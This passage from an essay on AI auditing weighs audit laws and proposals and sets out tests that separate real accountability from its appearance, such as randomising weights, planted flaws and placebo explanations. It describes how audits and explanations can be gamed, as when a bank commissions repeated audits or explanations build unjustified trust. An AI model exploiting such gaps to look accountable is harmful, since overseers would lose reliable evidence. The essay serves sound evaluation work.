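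The model's other assumptions are also strong. One vendor makes its choices once, everybody knows how risky the system is, and each unit of effort reduces the chance of harm by the same amount until that chance is zero. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any industry. The model also leaves out reputation built up over time and competition between vendors, which probably mattered most in the facial-analysis case.

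The formula still helps explain Local Law 144. It multiplies the audit's exposure by the penalty, so even a perfect audit has no effect on the vendor if nobody penalises the harm it finds. The city issues fines for a missing audit but not for a biased tool. A lawsuit could supply the missing penalty, and since December 2025 New York State's human rights law has expressly allowed discrimination claims based on a practice's effects alone. But a larger penalty also gives employers more reason to hide a bad audit. The model excludes this response because it assumes that the vendor can't suppress Δ.

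Another approach is to penalise the harm directly. Since January 2026, using AI in employment decisions with a discriminatory effect has been a civil rights violation in Illinois, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The state requires employers to tell people that they use AI, but doesn't require an audit. In the model, liability for outcomes increases the vendor's effort even if ordinary evidence is weak. In practice, a rejected candidate would still have to show that the tool disadvantages her group, and without an audit she may have no figures to support her claim.

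### Duties to act on a finding

Newer rules and proposals differ considerably in what they require once an auditor finds a fault. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including their recommendation algorithms. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions. In California, a 2025 bill, SB 813, would have created state-approved private bodies to certify AI systems, much like the licensed verifiers that Scholl criticises. Another bill from that year, AB 1405, would have set up a state register of AI auditors.

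The White House accord is the newest of these arrangements. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| Rule or proposal | Who must act on a bad finding | What follows if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Nobody | Nothing under this law, which punishes only missing audits, postings and notices |
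| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform, which has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify refusing | The European Commission can investigate, and can fine a platform that breaks the act up to 6% of its worldwide turnover |
| EU code of practice | The developer, which decides whether the risk is acceptable and must not go ahead if it isn't | The Commission can test the model, demand changes, and fine a developer that breaches the AI Act up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
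| SB 813 (2025 version) | The developer, if it wants to keep its certificate | It can lose the certificate, and with it a defence in some lawsuits |
| AB 1405 (2025 version) | Nobody, since the bill regulates auditors | People can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, but not a company's failure to fix its model |
| White House accord | The company | No legal penalty |

Article 37 has the clearest procedure. A platform that receives anything less than a fully positive opinion must answer each recommendation in writing and later publish the audit and its answer, except for confidential details. It may refuse a recommendation if it explains why and describes what it has done instead. A platform could therefore reject good advice every year without breaching this article, but the Commission and the public would have its reasons on record. If the bank had this duty, it would have to narrow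 the gap or defend it, which is close to the justification Babic and colleagues want.

It's less clear how much the audits contribute to enforcement. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before the first audits were due. A regulator that can investigate for itself doesn't have to wait for an audit, though an audit might help it decide where to look.

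Under the code of practice, the developer judges its own model after hearing from the evaluators. The Commission can overrule the developer, but needs enough expertise to recognise when the developer is wrong. SB 813 relied instead on an incentive, offering companies an extra defence in court if their systems were certified. Only a company that feared being sued would have valued this. A verifier's mistake could also have hurt the people the bill was meant to protect, because someone injured by a wrongly certified system would have faced that defence.

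Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. A company that ignored its auditor would break a public promise, and might lose customers or face a stricter law as a result. The facial-analysis audit suggests that publicity can be enough to make companies act when the finding is a simple number that outsiders can check. A finding about an unreleased language model is rarely like that, and the public may never learn of it.

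## Tests that separate accountability from its appearance

Fines, lawsuits and bad publicity can only correct faults that somebody reports. If an auditor reports none, the bank's customers need to know whether she would have written the same report about a bad model. If so, the report isn't evidence about the model, however thorough it looks.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 100 banks use lending models, and 20 of the models are bad. An audit flags 60% of bad models and 10% of good ones, so it flags 12 bad models and 8 good ones. It passes the other 8 bad models and 72 good ones. Of the 80 models that pass, 8 are bad, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is bad from 20% to 10%. The same calculation in odds is

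odds after a pass = odds before × (share of bad models that pass ÷ share of good models that pass)

which here gives 1/4 × 0.4/0.9 = 1/9, or one bad model for every nine good ones.

If 20 of 100 models are bad, an audit that passes all of them leaves a 20% chance that a passed model is bad. An audit that flags 10% of the good models and 10% of the bad ones leaves the same chance, because it passes 72 good models and 18 bad ones. This second audit is harder to recognise as worthless because it sometimes fails a bank. An auditor who points to the clients she has failed hasn't yet shown that she fails bad models more often than good ones.

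A bank can also weaken a good audit by repeating it. Suppose it can hire up to three auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and publish only a pass. A bad model then gets at least one pass 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), and a good model almost always does. A published pass now lowers the chance that the model is bad only to about 16%. Readers of a certificate therefore need to know how many audits the bank commissioned.

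The 60% and 10% in this example are invented, and ordinary audit reports don't include such figures. Auditing games can provide such figures if some of the models are sound. Other tests examine the explanation instead of the auditor.

### Randomising the model

One way to test whether an explanation depends on a model is to scramble the model and see if the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced this test for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew a new map at each stage.

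Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed when the network was randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random, and they looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. With some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible but the positive and negative signs were scrambled. Someone judging by eye could easily have accepted such a map, even though it no longer showed which pixels counted for or against the answer.

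Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant to the network's prediction.

One weakness of the test is that its result depends on the images, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows. If a photograph shows only a bird, the saliency map has little else to highlight, whatever the model has learned. The paper therefore uses images containing both a digit and a shape, with one model trained to name the digit and another the shape. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the answer, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021)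 suggests that the result also depends on how researchers randomise the weights. Failing the test is therefore good evidence against an explanation method on the kind of data tested, but it doesn't establish that the method fails on other data.

Passing a test against randomised networks shows that an explanation responds to the model, but the explanation can still describe the model wrongly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to human emotions because they hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The paper recommends routinely testing every interpretability method against randomised networks, but calls this a low bar.

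Several popular tools for interpreting language models struggle to meet even a low standard. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into thousands of components, in the hope that each will match a recognisable concept. A second language model then describes each component, and researchers score the description by how well it predicts where the component becomes active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings, though random copies of the smallest models scored lower.

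The tool may still have found something in the trained models. Ordinary text has patterns that even a random network may pass along, and a component that responds to a single word is easy to describe. But in the trained models, unlike the random ones, components in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. The standard score did not capture this difference, so an auditor who reported only a high score would have given readers very little information.

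Researchers can randomise the tool as well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked equally well for editing facts in a model. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four designs tested reproduced about 71% of the variation but found only 7–9% of the features.

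Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested tools that use one language model to describe another's internal activity in words. As a control, they gave the describing model only the text the other model had read. On standard questions, such as which currency a country uses, this control did at least as well on average as the tools that had access to the internal activity.

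They then trained a model on facts about invented people and their tastes. The describing model, which had not been trained on these facts, got every one of them wrong. When the researchers trained only the describing model on the facts, it gave "correct" answers between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the tool and the question. A faithful description would have scored close to zero, because the model under examination did not contain the facts.

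A bank could run into the same problem if it used a language model to draft refusal letters from the application and the decision. The language model would probably write an equally convincing paragraph about low income if the refusal came from a credit model with random weights. The examiner could check this by mixing random refusals in with the real ones.

### Predicting decisions that nobody has explained

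If an explanation describes how a model decides, its readers should be able to predict decisions they haven't seen, as Zerilli requires. To test this, an examiner shows one group some decisions with explanations and another group the same decisions without them, then asks both groups to predict new decisions. The second group is necessary because people can learn a lot from decisions alone.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a test of this kind, in which 189 people chose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming a state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the answer from an online calculator. One group also received a useful explanation, for example that someone who will live long should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second group received an empty explanation, such as that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits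 in the long run, and a third received none. All three then did ten new cases without help.

| Explanation during practice | Average error on new cases |
|---|---|
| Useful | 2.5 years |
| None | 2.9 years |
| Empty | 3.1 years |

The useful explanations clearly beat the empty ones. Their advantage over no explanation was less certain, because it was statistically significant for participants' accuracy bonuses but not for the size of their errors. Participants were equally satisfied with the program whether its explanations were useful or empty, so a satisfaction survey would have missed this difference. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand for a calculator with known rules, so the experiment supports the prediction test but doesn't show that LIME or SHAP would pass it.

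An explanation can pass a prediction test just because the test is easy. The scores that Heap and colleagues examined also test prediction, with a language model as the reader, and random networks did well on them because single-word patterns are easy to predict. Suppose a lending model's penalty for certain postcodes changes three decisions in every 100. A reader who doesn't know about the penalty can still predict 97% of decisions correctly.

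The examiner should therefore include pairs of applications that differ in one detail, such as postcode, and ask which the model will approve. She should also choose the pairs after the bank has committed to its explanations, so that the bank can't write them to suit the test.

### Giving people an empty explanation

Drug trials compare a medicine with a placebo because patients often feel better after taking anything, and explanations may need the same comparison. In an experiment published in 1978 by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. For a small job, 60% agreed when she gave no reason, 94% when she said she was in a rush, and 93% when she said only that she had to make copies, which is true of anyone waiting to use a photocopier.

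Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried this with a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Some participants saw real explanations, some saw none, and others saw empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details because the algorithm required them. The groups that got real and empty explanations reported similar trust, generally higher than the group that got none. Four of the ten people who got empty explanations chose the salad, as did four of the ten who got real ones and none of those who got no explanation.

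Groups of ten are too small to establish an effect, and later results are mixed. In the pension experiment, people given empty explanations were no more satisfied with their practice than people given none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019) that obviously weak explanations made people underestimate an image classifier's accuracy.

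If real and empty explanations raise trust equally, a rise in trust is no evidence that the real ones are true, although they may be. A bank that reports how much its customers trust its explanations therefore provides no information about the model. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust, a psychological state, from reliance on a system whose performance people can verify. A better experiment would measure whether explanations help people rely on the system when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, found that no type of explanation helped people do this, although one type made people say they trusted the system more.

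*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured it for a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Half the answers were wrong. The table shows how many answers of each kind people accepted, with the last column calculated from the published accuracy rates.

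| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures don't fully support this. Seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, and overall accuracy was the same as with arguments for and against. People did accept fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, which matters more if a wrong answer could hurt someone. With 25 people in each group, differences of a few points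 could easily be chance.

When people saw the model's full reasoning, 42% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 47% when they saw only the answer. In the terms of the worked example, reading the reasoning was a real but weak audit.

### The same flaw in an opaque and a transparent model

None of these tests directly compares an opaque model that has an attached layer with a transparent model. To do that, an experimenter would put the same flaw in both models and have equally skilled auditors look for it.

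An experiment by Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, comes fairly close to such a test. They built a model that predicted Black men would fail the bar exam, the American test for lawyers, and everyone else would pass. Because most people pass, it was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicted everyone would pass. Eighty-three people looked at eight candidates and the model's predictions. Some also saw accuracy figures, and others saw those plus charts of each candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All this information was true, but none of it revealed the model's rule.

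People who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with about 70% for the others, and reported more trust in it than people who saw the least. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either other group. Nobody worked out the whole rule. However, on most of the direct questions about fairness, the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

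The rule fits in one sentence, so a fourth group could have read it. The experiment would then have compared a transparent model with an opaque one that had explanations attached. Showing the same panels with a fair model would also have helped. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the extra information raised trust in the unfair model more or less than it would have in a fair one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh's apartment experiment compared people who could see a model's formula with people who couldn't. But the participants were estimating prices, not auditing the model, and those who couldn't see the formula had no explanation tool.

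A fuller test for lending could use four models: a readable rule list with a postcode penalty, an opaque network trained to make the same decisions, and a version of each without the penalty. Auditors would get the same number of hours with every model, plus an explanation tool for the opaque ones. The experimenter would count how often auditors found the penalty and how often they reported one that wasn't there.

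The rule list and its opaque twin would give identical answers to any application, so auditors' results could differ between the two only if the auditors read the model or knew its type. If they found the penalty in 90% of rule lists but only 60% of networks, with equal false alarm rates, the gap would measure how much the networks' opacity hindered them. If they did equally well on both, the attached tool would be an adequate substitute for transparency in finding this particular flaw. The test would be much harder to run on language models, because no readable twin of a leading model exists. Researchers could instead compare small weight-sparse models with ordinary ones of similar ability.

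### What each test predicts

The removal test identifies a detachable layer but doesn't measure how well the layer works. The tests in the table measure that, and each has a possible result that would count against the layer. Most of them concern the quality of the information, so a bank could pass every test except the last and still ignore its auditor's findings. The last test needs a comparison group, as in the follow-up to the facial-analysis audit, because an audited company might have fixed the fault without the audit.

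| Test | If accountability is real | If it is only apparent | Who could run it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise the model's weights | The explanation changes or stops making sense | The explanation looks just as plausible | The developer, or an auditor with a copy of the model | The weights and the explanation tool |
| Predict unseen decisions | Readers of the explanation beat people who saw only decisions, including on pairs that differ in one detail | Both groups do equally well | An auditor or researcher with volunteers | Queries on invented cases |
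| Give an empty explanation | Real explanations help people accept right decisions and reject wrong ones, and empty ones don't | Trust rises equally with both | A regulator, consumer group or researcher | Sample explanations, and decisions known to be right or wrong |
| Put the same flaw in an opaque and a transparent model | Auditors find it about equally often in both, with few false alarms | Auditors find it in the transparent model and miss it in the opaque one | A research group or government institute | The ability to train both models |
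| Plant flaws in some models and leave others sound | Auditors flag flawed models much more often than sound ones | Auditors flag both about equally often | A government institute, or a developer working with outside auditors | Permission to retrain copies of the model |
| Follow what happens after a finding | The fault shrinks more at audited companies than at similar unaudited ones, including on tests they didn't expect | Reports appear and the fault remains | Anyone, if the system is open to the public; otherwise a regulator | Results from before and after the audit for both groups |
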